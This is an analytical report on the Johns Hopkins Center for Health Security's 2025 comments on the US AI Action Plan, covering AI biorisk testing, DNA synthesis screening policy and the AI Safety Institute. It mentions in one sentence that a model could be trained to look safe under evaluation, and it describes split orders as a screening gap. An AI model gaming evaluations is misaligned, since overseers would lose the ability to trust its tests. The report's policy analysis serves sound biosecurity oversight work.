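# The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

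## US policy on AI and biological risk when comments were invited in early 2025

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center) is a university research centre on biological threats. On 15 March 2025 it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) written comments (the submission) on how to keep artificial intelligence from helping anyone make a biological weapon. OSTP was gathering advice for a national AI Action Plan. In *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, Melissa Hopkins, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby (2025) asked the government, on the Center's behalf, to develop methods for testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities, invest in data and computing, keep a federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and train people who work across AI and biology.

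In March 2025, a new administration had cancelled its predecessor's main order on AI but had not yet said what would replace it. The DNA screening policy and the government's AI testing institute had both lost much of their official backing. The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, and on 5 November 2026 the government issued a new national screening policy in place of the one the Center had wanted to keep. By the end of 2026, the submission's requests could be compared with what the government had done.

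### The request for comments

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 instruction to federal agencies on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which also revoked other Biden orders. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It gave his advisers 180 days, until late July, to produce an Action Plan, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

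The call for public input, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February. A coordination office at the National Science Foundation issued it on OSTP's behalf. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages by the end of 15 March. The notice lists about twenty possible subjects, including chips, energy, export controls, risks, safety standards and national security, but not biology. OSTP also said that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate", so the Center was asking the new administration to keep something that had grown out of an order the administration had just denounced.

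The coordination office, NITRD (2025), counts 10,068 responses.

Comments on a request for information have almost no legal force. An agency proposing a binding regulation must consider public comments and answer the significant ones, or a court can strike the regulation down, but a request for information creates no such duty. OSTP promised only to take comments "into consideration", and the notice ruled out treating a response as an offer that could become a contract. The finished plan would not bind anyone either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that analysed the comments, contrasts the Action Plan with the executive orders released alongside it, which do bind agencies.

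The most a respondent could hope for was that an official would read a proposal and adopt it. Adoption is hard to establish afterwards because every response had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". With ten thousand responses, many proposals must also have overlapped. A passage in the Action Plan that resembles the Center's submission is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the passage came from it.

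### Two ways AI could add to biological risk

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security distinguishes two dangers. AI could reduce the expertise and resources a malicious person needs to make a biological weapon, so more people would be able to do harm. It could also increase the maximum harm possible, because a pathogen designed with AI might be worse than any available without it.

These dangers correspond roughly to two kinds of model. A general language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can explain and troubleshoot in words, so the main worry is that it brings novices closer to what trained people can already do. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and produces biological outputs, such as new sequences. Someone with the skill to use one might design something that experts could not have made unaided, which would raise the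 ceiling of harm. The distinction between the two kinds of model is already becoming less clear. Hopkins and colleagues expected that AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, would not fit neatly into either category. An agent that could run a biological model for a novice would combine both dangers.

The difference matters most for testing. Evaluators can test a language model by asking it exam questions and scoring the answers. Hopkins and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot apply such tests directly to biological models, because these models do not answer in natural language.

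In March 2025, the Center judged that the frontier models then available did not yet have capabilities that could lead to large-scale biological harm. It expected such capabilities to become more likely over "the coming year or two", based on the pace of technical progress and AI companies' own forecasts. It therefore argued for having tests ready in advance.

### How synthesis screening works

A dangerous design on a computer can do harm only after someone turns it into physical material. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, who use synthesis screening to check what they sell and to whom. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), a paper from the Center, describes synthesis as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse because it turns a digital sequence into genetic material. Hopkins is also the submission's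 lead author, so the paper restates the submission's case and is not independent support for it.

A customer orders DNA or RNA by sending the supplier its sequence as a string of letters. Software compares this string with databases of known sequences, one stretch at a time, with each stretch containing a fixed number of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a stretch counts as a "sequence of concern" under the federal test if its closest match belongs to a federally regulated organism or toxin, unless the identical sequence also occurs in something unregulated.

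The supplier also confirms the customer's identity on every order. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier checks whether the person and the institution are legitimate, whether they have a plausible need for the material, and whether they mean to pass it on. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists warning signs from the official guidance, such as a proposed use that does not match the customer's job. The supplier ships the order if the answers satisfy it and can refuse if they do not. Where suspicion remains, the guidance refers the supplier to the FBI. The supplier keeps records whether or not it ships the order.

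Companies that sell synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA, which showed how patchy the checks were. An industry consortium agreed on a common protocol in 2009, and the US health department published guidance in 2010 and again in 2023, but both the protocol and the guidance were voluntary. By 2024, according to Mehta and Hopkins, the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently, so a customer refused by one supplier could try another.

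Some specialists doubt that buying DNA is as effective a chokepoint as the Center believes. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a RAND Corporation history, records their view that buying DNA is only the start of a complicated process and that other routes to a pathogen exist. Others have argued that the real barrier is hands-on laboratory knowledge, which is hard to write down. This objection weakens if AI systems become good at supplying such knowledge, so the Center's worry about novices is also an argument for screening.

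### The 2024 Framework

The White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (the 2024 Framework), released in April 2024 and revised that September, used federal research money to make screening more than voluntary. Epstein and colleagues trace the idea to a federal advisory board that recommended it in 2006. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told OSTP to write the standard and told agencies that fund life sciences research to make following it a condition of funding.

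Researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines for making them, from companies that declared they followed the 2024 Framework. No company had to make that declaration, but one that declined would lose its federally funded customers, who make up a very large part of the US market. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, had predicted that such a condition would be a strong incentive. The requirement did not apply to laboratories without federal funding.

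The declaration was a self-attestation, which a supplier either posted on its website or gave to both the customer and the funding agency. Someone with authority to speak for the company had to sign it, and the company had to update it every January and warn customers if it stopped complying. As of early 2025, nobody inspected the screening itself. Biden's order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write technical specifications and ways to check conformity, and had asked the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Epstein and colleagues report that neither agency had delivered these when Trump revoked the order.

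OSTP gave researchers and their institutions until 26 April 2025 to comply. Stricter rules for suppliers and for makers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA) were to take effect on 13 October 2026.

| | Before 13 October 2026 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch checked | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Short pieces that could be joined together | No specific duty | Supplier looks for them within and across a customer's orders |
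| Sequences covered | Those of regulated organisms and toxins | Also, as far as possible, harmful sequences from unregulated sources |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Maker vets the buyer and tracks legitimate use | Machine also checks each sequence before making it |

A shorter screening window catches smaller fragments but produces more false alarms for staff to investigate. The benchtop rule addressed the use of synthesis machines that laboratories own themselves. A laboratory with its own machine no longer places an order for each sequence, so its sequences go unchecked unless the machine screens them.

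### Why the Framework's status was uncertain

Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 Framework nearly eight weeks before the Center wrote its comments, but OSTP did not withdraw the Framework itself. Hopkins and colleagues write that by then the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Defense, Agriculture and Energy had "reportedly" added the condition to their own funding terms.

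The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a letter of 22 November 2024 to its grants officers, supplies the clause for new life sciences awards and requires recipients to pass it on to anyone they fund. The letter stays in force until the department supersedes or cancels it, so it did not lapse with Biden's order. The department's laboratories kept the requirement too. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.49* (2025), a contract clause on its website, still requires contractors to use attesting suppliers in a version revised on 20 February 2025, a month after the revocation. Some universities went further than required; Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025), for example, applied the rule from 26 April to all life sciences research, whatever its funding.

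A laboratory that had accepted an award with this clause therefore still had to honour it. But the presidential instruction that made agencies include the clause was gone, so an agency could leave it out of its next round of awards. Suppliers had to guess whether a yearly attestation and an expensive upgrade for 2026 were still worthwhile.

The Center ran a website that helped customers and suppliers comply with the 2024 Framework, and it was getting many questions about whether the Framework still applied. It expected that new attestations had slowed, but gave no figures. It also feared that agencies' existing terms might not include the stricter 2026 rules without direction from the White House. This concern was generally fair, but it did not apply to the Department of Energy, whose letter already included the change to 50 nucleotides. The government did not officially address the Framework's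 future until May 2025, when Executive Order 14292 called for it to be revised or replaced.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Center wanted the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body within NIST, to test AI models. AISI had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). It also ran a consortium of outside organisations that included the Center. In October 2024 AISI asked for views on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, and in November it set up a taskforce with other parts of government to test models for national security risks. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on preventing misuse, with an appendix on biology.

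AISI and the draft guidance both had an uncertain future. Congress had not passed a bill that would have given AISI a basis in statute, and the guidance cited as its authority Executive Order 14110, which had since been revoked. AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Fortune (2025) reported that neither body had permanent leadership. The government left AISI's staff out of February's international AI summit in Paris. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing unnamed sources, then reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people across the agency.

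Kelly wrote on her departure that no other group in the government could match AISI's technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but the Center took much the same view and wanted the work to continue there. It also allowed for the possibility that the work would not, addressing its requests throughout the submission to "AISI or its equivalent". That wording would still make sense if the administration closed or renamed the institute. The administration renamed it in June 2025.

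## What the Center recommended in March 2025

In its comments to the new administration, the Center agreed that it was "advisable to avoid excessive regulations that attempt to eliminate all potential risks". It used the language of Executive Order 14179 to present its proposals as a way to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It addressed only the misuse of American AI by foreign adversaries or other malicious people to make biological weapons. None of its four recommendations would have placed a new legal duty on an AI company.

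The Center's premise, that the models of March 2025 could not yet enable large-scale biological harm, was common. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) had reported the previous August that experts at OpenAI and RAND saw no added bioweapon risk from the language models of the day. The Center offered no test results of its own to support the premise, but its whole plan depended on it. The government had time to develop tests first and standards afterwards if dangerous capabilities were a year or two away, but not if they had already arrived.

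### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Developers "grow" an AI model by training it, as Hopkins and colleagues put it, rather than designing it to a specification as engineers do with a computer chip. They cannot predict well which abilities will emerge, so they cannot simply design out the dangerous ones beforehand, and someone has to examine the finished model.

The Center wanted AISI or its equivalent to work out how. AI companies had repeatedly told the Center, in AISI's consortium and at a meeting the Center held with them in November 2023, that they wanted the government to name the biological risks that worried it most. Companies with few biologists on staff found it hard to choose among the many threats they might test for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological AI, reported that developers and policymakers still had no clear and consistent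 boundaries around the riskiest capabilities.

The Center's requests on testing run over several pages of the submission, but they fit together as a procedure:

1. AISI ranks possible outcomes by severity and starts with the AI capabilities that could lead to a national or global mass-casualty event.
2. It decides which models need testing for which of these capabilities.
3. With companies and outside scientists, it builds a standard set of ready-made tests, the "COC Evaluation Suite" (COC stands for capability of concern), and updates it as the technology changes.
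4. It advises developers on which safeguards suit which level of risk.
5. Once reliable methods exist, it writes standards and certifies outside evaluators, who can run the tests so that each company need not invent its own.

The Center left most of the hard decisions in these steps to AISI. It did not define a mass-casualty event, propose risk levels, specify which test results should trigger which safeguards, or set a deadline.

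The Center had been more specific three months earlier, when AISI asked for views on chemical and biological models. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the source of the test suite, singled out three groups of biological AI models for scrutiny: those whose developers claim a capability of concern, those trained on highly sensitive biological data, and those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. It also said reviewers could assess models without running them and pass only the worrying ones on for testing. The March submission does not repeat the computing threshold, which came from the order that Trump had since revoked.

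In the summer of 2024 the Center brought together specialists in biology, AI and national security, who identified seven AI capabilities that could make the worst biological events easier to cause. The submission gives two examples, both about designing pathogens that would escape immunity or spread more easily. For the full list it cites *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* article that urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve most attention. Two of the article's five authors, Cicero and Inglesby, also wrote the submission. A third worked at the Center and the other two at RAND. The list is therefore expert judgement collected by the Center, which advised AISI to look for further capabilities.

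The argument for starting with the worst outcomes is mainly about cost. Nobody can test a model for every ability that might contribute to an accident or crime, and a company told only to guard against "biosecurity risks" might run dozens of expensive tests for fear of missing a risk. The submission illustrates this with two pictures, made with the AI model Grok 3, of a search for a needle in a haystack with and without government guidance. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, which explains the same approach more fully, acknowledges that it departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which focuses more on accidents that are less serious but more common. The approach also gives priority to agents that spread from person to person, so tests for agents that don't would come later, even though those agents can still kill many people.

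Both of the submission's examples also concern pathogens worse than any now available. They are less relevant to the other danger, that a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do. An evaluation suite built only around pathogen design could miss that danger.

Exam questions do not work on biological models that do not use words, so in its December response the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed using tests that developers already run to measure performance. Its example was ESM3, a large protein model whose developers compared two versions, one of them trained without sequences resembling potentially concerning viral proteins. They checked each version's predictions about viral proteins against laboratory results. The filtered version did worse on viral proteins without losing too much performance on other proteins. The comparison measured a risky ability and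 showed that a safeguard, filtering the training data, had reduced it.

This method needs little new laboratory work because the data already exist, and the Center pointed to a public collection of 217 datasets. But developers have no commercial reason to measure whether their models can produce sequences that evade synthesis screening, so AISI would have to write those tests from scratch. The Center acknowledged that automated testing of so many kinds of model remained a challenge.

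Researchers at Scale AI, Princeton and other institutions outside government have since built a broadly similar test framework, described in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). It scores models on their understanding of viruses without using exam questions. The researchers found that risky knowledge may remain in a model, where simple techniques can draw it out, and concluded that filtering the training data is not enough on its own. A good result on the ESM3 comparison could therefore overstate how safe a model is once a determined user has modified it.

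**Extending oversight to computational research.** For biological models, the Center also wanted AISI to build on a May 2024 federal policy on dual-use research, meaning research with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could misuse. The Center asked for best-practice guidance that would extend this policy to work done entirely on computers, in companies as well as public institutions. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that biological models can increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments. Oversight limited to experiments would miss that work. The previous administration had begun the extension, and the Center encouraged the new one to continue.

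The Center argued that the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was well suited to evaluate AI models because it already had many of the government's AI experts and could bring in other agencies and outside scientists. The Center expected AISI's role to grow as companies released AI agents, because agents from different companies would interact and most tests so far had examined one model at a time. Rival companies might not want to share what they knew, but a trusted public body could coordinate the testing. The Center also warned, citing research on deceptive models, that a developer could train a model to look safe in an evaluation when it was not. It did not explain how its proposed suite of evaluations would detect this.

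### The funding figure for AISI

The Center called "substantial and sustained funding" for AISI essential. It suggested that the administration work with Congress to revive the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that lapsed when the previous Congress ended. According to the submission, the bill would have authorised $500,000 to $1,250,000 a year and established AISI in law.

The bill would have established AISI in law, but the funding range was for a different body. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), as reported by the Senate committee in December 2024, gives no funding figure in its section on AISI. The range appears near the end, where the bill allows NIST's director to transfer that much each year to a new Foundation for Standards and Metrology, a non-profit corporation outside the government that would have supported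 NIST's general work on measurement and technical standards. An earlier U.S. Senate draft contains neither the foundation nor the figure.

The error leaves the submission without a cost estimate for its main recommendation. The figure was also an odd one to cite in support of substantial funding, since about a million dollars a year would pay for only a small team.

Hopkins and colleagues did not discuss a part of the bill that was closer to their subject. That part would have had NIST and the Department of Energy run a voluntary testing programme and consider how its tests applied to AI systems that were trained mainly on biological sequences and could help create a pandemic or a biological weapon. The bill gave AISI no new enforcement powers. Senators introduced a new version, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in February 2026.

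### Preserving the 2024 Framework

The Center called synthesis screening "one of the last lines of defense" against misuse. It asked the administration to preserve the 2024 Framework and say publicly that it remained government policy. The Center also wanted officials to extend the deadline for federally funded buyers by "a couple of months" and to consider asking suppliers and customers what guidance they needed. The Center's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (2025) later included screening among its main recommendations.

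The Center wanted the rule kept, and its request for an extension was consistent with that. The deadline of 26 April was only six weeks away, and buyers did not know whether it still applied. By setting a new date, the administration would have confirmed that the policy was still in effect.

The questions sent to the Center's compliance website are good evidence that people were unsure about the Framework, although the Center did not count them. Its evidence that attestations had slowed was weaker. Many suppliers had asked to join its public list of companies that attested to screening, but they did so before OSTP moved the deadline to April 2025. The extension could explain a slowdown as well as uncertainty could, because it made attesting less urgent. If so, another extension might also slow attestations.

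The Center also wanted White House direction on the stricter 2026 rules. It did not ask for anyone to verify that suppliers that attested to screening were doing it.

### Data, computing and training

The recommendation on data and computing was about using AI defensively to predict how viruses will mutate, detect outbreaks earlier and develop medicines faster. In a review of these opportunities, the Center's researchers had found that shortages of data and computing power stood in the way. Many fields of biology and health care lack enough good data, and artificially generated data may not fill the gap because scientists often have to check them with experiments that last months or years. Small research groups and start-ups also cannot afford the computers needed to train advanced models.

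The Center's main proposal here was the CREATE AI Act, a bill with bipartisan support in both houses of Congress. It would fully establish the National AI Research Resource, a programme, piloted since January 2024, that gives researchers access to computing and data. The Center noted that Lynne Parker, who had led the task force that first planned the resource, was now the second most senior official at OSTP, the office that would read the comments.

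Better biological data could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. The Center acknowledged this and asked the administration to "consider carefully" how to balance open data against such risks, but it proposed no rule for doing so. In a footnote, it declined to say whether AI would help defenders more than attackers because the field was too young. It called for "aggressive investments" in biological AI without taking a position on that question, which makes its testing recommendation more important to the plan.

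The Center's last recommendation was to train people who understand both AI and biology, especially people who can test models and reduce the risks they find. It suggested creating specialised certification programmes, making it simpler to recruit technical experts, and asking Congress to fund NIST. It drew on the National Security Commission on AI, which had urged the government in 2021 to build up its technical workforce. The Center did not specify a number of people or a budget, but its plan to use certified outside evaluators would require enough people able to do the work.

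### Would safety standards enlarge the market?

The Center told the administration that biosecurity would also be good for business, because independent testing would make customers trust AI and so enlarge the market. It used the DNA synthesis industry as its model. American members of the industry's trade association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had led the industry in safety and were, the Center wrote, "also leaders in the market".

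The submission supports that claim by citing the consortium's membership and a report on the size of the DNA synthesis market. The membership list can show that large suppliers screen their orders, but neither source can show that screening made them large. Showing that would require comparing similar suppliers that did and did not screen, or comparing a supplier's sales before and after it began screening. The submission describes no such comparison.

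The leading companies could easily have screened because they were already large. Screening requires software and staff to investigate suspicious orders, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. That would also explain why smaller suppliers screened less consistently. The 2024 Framework could not have made these companies leaders, because its deadline for buyers had not yet arrived.

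The submission extends the argument to medicines, medical devices and cybersecurity, where it says companies with strong safety standards have also come to dominate. Most of the reports it cites for this are about the market for testing services, such as the calibration of medical equipment. Mandatory testing creates business for testers, but that doesn't show that customers buy more of the tested products, which is what matters to an AI company.

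The Center said the effect on markets depends on having standards first, along with certification, trade agreements and "regulatory requirements". It asked for standards and certified evaluators, but did not ask that anyone be required to use them.

NTI (2025), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, answered the same request for comments a day earlier with a different economic argument. Its *Public Comment Response to RFI* said that American leadership on AI safety and synthesis screening abroad could help ensure a "level playing field" for American companies. This suggests that safeguards cost money and that foreign rivals could gain by skipping them, since American companies would need less protection if screening reliably won customers. NTI's argument is easier to defend because it does not require safety to be profitable in itself.

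The Center also made two narrower economic points that don't depend on whether screening made any company a market leader. Clear government guidance could save companies from testing for everything, and a serious incident involving one company's model could damage public trust in all of them. The submission has no figures for either point.

### What the Center did not ask for

The Center did not propose requiring developers to get a licence to build or release a model, or to pass a test before release. Some of its own researchers had gone further the year before. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) called voluntary commitments important but insufficient, and proposed that governments "pass legislation and set mandatory rules" for advanced biological models. When TIME reported on that paper, Cicero nonetheless told the magazine that the last thing the researchers wanted was to cripple the industry.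 The March submission kept this concern for innovation but dropped the call for binding rules. It also dropped the December response's request for guidelines on sharing model weights, the files that allow others to run and modify a model. Hopkins and colleagues do not explain these changes, which suit an administration hostile to regulation.

The Center defended the existing screening policy but did not ask the government to extend it to privately funded laboratories or to make screening a legal requirement for suppliers.

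## What the July 2025 Action Plan adopted, changed and left out

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the Center wrote to OSTP. By then the administration had acted on two subjects the Center had commented on. In May, President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the screening policy that the Center wanted to keep, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its role. Parts of the Action Plan repeat these decisions, which makes it harder to tell whether the Center's comments had any effect.

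### Executive Order 14292 and the renamed institute

The 2024 Framework's deadline for buyers, 26 April, passed without any word from the White House. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Most of the order concerns gain-of-function research, work that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous, and it does not mention AI. One paragraph gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the 2024 Framework so that suppliers would adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Agencies that fund life sciences research still had to ensure that synthetic DNA came from suppliers that followed the updated rules.

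The order added penalties for breaking the rules. A grant recipient could immediately lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences grants for up to five years, and the government could treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Recipients would also have to agree that compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who obtain federal money by deceit.

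Trump also gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy for screening in laboratories without federal funding, and to propose legislation if existing powers fell short. The Center had not asked for this in its March submission, but it did in a one-page brief the next month, *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025). There it estimated that the federal government funded 75% of life sciences research, and urged Congress to cover the other 25% by extending the Framework to all buyers. The Center also said in the brief that some companies skip screening to cut costs and that the market favours them, which is hard to reconcile with the submission's claim that screening is good for business.

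Trump's order of 5 May 2025 also told OSTP to revise or replace the May 2024 policy on dual-use research, which the Center had wanted AISI to extend to computational work. The policy was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

On 3 June, AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But he gave CAISI much of the work that the Johns Hopkins Center had wanted AISI to do. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might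 threaten national security.

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and named biosecurity as an example. The Center had asked for tests of capabilities it thought models did not yet have. If CAISI took "demonstrable" to mean risks already shown in a working model, it would start testing later than the Center wanted.

### Screening with enforcement

"Invest in Biosecurity" is the last section of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and takes up less than a page. It warns that AI could create new ways for malicious people to synthesise pathogens, and recommends three actions:

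- require federally funded institutions to use suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening of sequences and customers, and enforce the requirement;
- set up a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers;
- have CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions build and maintain AI evaluations related to national security.

The Action Plan's screening requirement is worded more broadly than the one the Center defended. The 2024 Framework applied to life sciences funding, whereas the Action Plan refers to all institutions with federal funding for "scientific research". Read literally, that would include a university whose only federal grant was in physics. But the section does not mention privately funded laboratories, which the May order required OSTP to address.

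The larger change was the White House's call for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The Center had asked the administration to preserve the 2024 Framework, which relied on suppliers' own declarations.

The Action Plan left open who would check the suppliers. The May order's penalties fall on grant recipients, who cannot see how well a supplier screens, so the penalties alone would not expose a supplier that screened badly. Someone would have to test the suppliers' systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed independent assessors for this in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), sent to OSTP two weeks before the Action Plan appeared, because "paper compliance" does not reveal how screening performs under pressure. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025), a public-private partnership of researchers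 in the field, told OSTP in its advice on the May order that the office could judge suppliers only on elements of screening it had clearly defined, a difficulty that any inspector would face.

### AI testing, data and recruitment

The recommendation on AI evaluations appears twice in the Action Plan, word for word, first in a section on frontier models (the most capable general AI systems) and again under biosecurity. The recommendation does not mention biology, but the frontier-model section lists biological weapons alongside cyberattacks and chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. That section puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier systems in partnership with their developers. The stated reason is that dangers in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

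Other sections of the plan cover the groundwork for testing. NIST, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would support the science of measuring AI models. CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. DOE and NSF would also pay for testbeds, controlled settings where researchers can try out AI systems.

The White House proposed minimum quality standards for biological and other scientific data used to train AI, and secure computing for work with restricted federal data. It also suggested a possible programme to sequence the genomes of all kinds of life on federal lands. It wanted agencies to prioritise recruiting "leading AI researchers", including for CAISI.

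| The Center's request | Provision in the Action Plan | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Develop methods for testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities | CAISI tests frontier models; other agencies support measurement science | Matches for frontier models; absent for specialised biological models |
| Start with capabilities that could cause mass casualties | No ranking of risks | Absent |
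| Advise developers on safeguards for each level of risk | None | Absent |
| Develop biosecurity standards for AI | Work on shared metrics, with no biosecurity standard | Weaker |
| Certify outside evaluators | None | Absent |
| Extend dual-use research guidance to computational work | None | Absent |
| Fund the institute and establish it in law | New tasks for CAISI, but no budget or legislation | Absent |
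| Keep screening as a condition of federal research money | A broader condition, with enforcement | Goes further |
| Reaffirm the 2024 Framework and extend its deadline | Enforcement in place of voluntary attestation; no deadline | Absent |
| Give direction on the 2026 rules for short sequences and benchtop machines | Screening for synthesis machines, but no technical rules | Weaker |
| Invest in biological data | Quality standards and a possible genome programme | Matches |
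| Weigh open data against biological risk | Controls on restricted federal data, but no rule for pathogen data | Weaker |
| Work with Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource fully | A larger pilot and preparations for lasting operation, but no legislation | Weaker |
| Train people in both AI and biology | Training in general AI skills and in trades such as electrical work | Absent |
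| Make it easier to recruit technical experts | Priority for recruiting AI researchers | Matches |

### Why suppliers would need to share data

The Center's submission did not ask for data sharing between suppliers, which is meant to address a weakness in screening that no supplier can fix alone.

A customer who wants a dangerous sequence that any careful supplier would refuse to make could split it in two and order each part from a different company. Each company checks only the part ordered from it, which may not resemble anything dangerous closely enough to raise an alarm, or may look reasonable for the research the customer describes. If both companies ship, a customer with the necessary laboratory skill could try to join the parts.

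The 2024 Framework's planned check for pieces that fit together would not have caught this split, because a supplier sees only the orders placed with it. Someone has to compare information from both companies to notice it.

Suppliers are competitors, and their customers' orders can reveal confidential research, so they have good reasons not to share their records with one another. In its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed that NIST appoint a third party to run a database where suppliers would report possible split orders and other suspicious behaviour. Suppliers could not use it to look up what a customer had bought elsewhere. NIST could accredit the operator for privacy and cybersecurity. The Center expected Congress would have to pay for the database.

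How much this database could detect would depend on what suppliers had to report. If a customer split an order between two companies and each part looked harmless, neither company would have a reason to report it. Detecting the split would require suppliers to submit ordinary orders too, in some protected form, which would intrude more on their customers' privacy.

The Action Plan's wording is also narrower than the Center's reading of it. The White House recommended sharing data "to screen for potentially fraudulent or malicious customers" and did not mention sequences or split orders. A shared list of customers that suppliers had refused would fit that description. It would stop a refused customer from going to another company, but would miss customers nobody yet suspected.

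### What the Action Plan left out

The full text in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), does not prioritize pandemic-level risks, although doing so was central to the Center's plan for testing. CAISI could therefore give a moderate chemical risk as much attention as a biological one that might kill millions.

The Action Plan also does not provide for certified outside evaluators. The closest equivalent in federal policy was Lutnick's June statement that CAISI would make voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. Such an agreement could let an evaluator work with CAISI, but it would not help AI companies identify competent evaluators, which certification was meant to do.

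The Action Plan also gives no guidance on computer-based dual-use research. At the time, OSTP was supposed to be rewriting the underlying policy under the May order, so there was no settled policy to extend. The order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research covers research "on an infectious agent or toxin" and does not mention computational design.

The Action Plan names CAISI in more than a dozen recommended actions but provides no money for it. Some of these actions are far from biology, such as checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and helping to write security standards for data centres. Congress controls spending, and the Action Plan does not attach sums to its other proposals, so the lack of a budget is less significant than it looks. But the Center had also asked the administration to work with Congress on funding or a law for the institute, and the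 White House could have endorsed that without naming a figure.

The Action Plan's training proposals are mostly about general AI skills and the people who will build data centres, such as electricians and heating and cooling technicians. None is for people who combine AI with biology. The recruitment provision could bring such people into government, but an agency could satisfy it by hiring AI researchers who know no biology.

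### How the Center read the plan

Melissa Hopkins wrote the Center's guide to the Action Plan shortly after the plan appeared, and her assessment was largely favourable. She counted the screening requirement, the evaluations by CAISI and security agencies, and the work on measurement science among the Center's main recommendations. She listed training in AI and biology as another, but acknowledged that the White House had addressed recruitment instead. She described data sharing as a main recommendation for the updated Framework, a separate policy from the Action Plan.

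Parts of Hopkins's account overstate how closely the plan matched the Center's recommendations. She wrote that the Center had wanted CAISI to prioritise biosecurity, and commended the evaluation provision in the biosecurity section. But that provision sets no priorities, as she implied by going on to urge CAISI to put pandemic-level risks first. She also called the screening requirement one of the Center's recommendations, without mentioning that the submission had defended the self-attestation that the White House wanted to replace.

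The guide's advice on carrying out the Action Plan goes well beyond the March submission. Hopkins argued that CAISI should test a very small number of biological AI models on the same footing as frontier systems. Her example was Evo 2, released in February 2025 and trained with 2.25×10^24 computing operations, more than 20 times the threshold for scrutiny that the Center had suggested in December 2024. Frontier models use more computing than that, but Hopkins argued that biological training data could make a smaller model more dangerous. She wanted CAISI to consider a model's data, generality and ability to work with other models as well as its size.

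She had reservations about three things that the White House wanted to promote.

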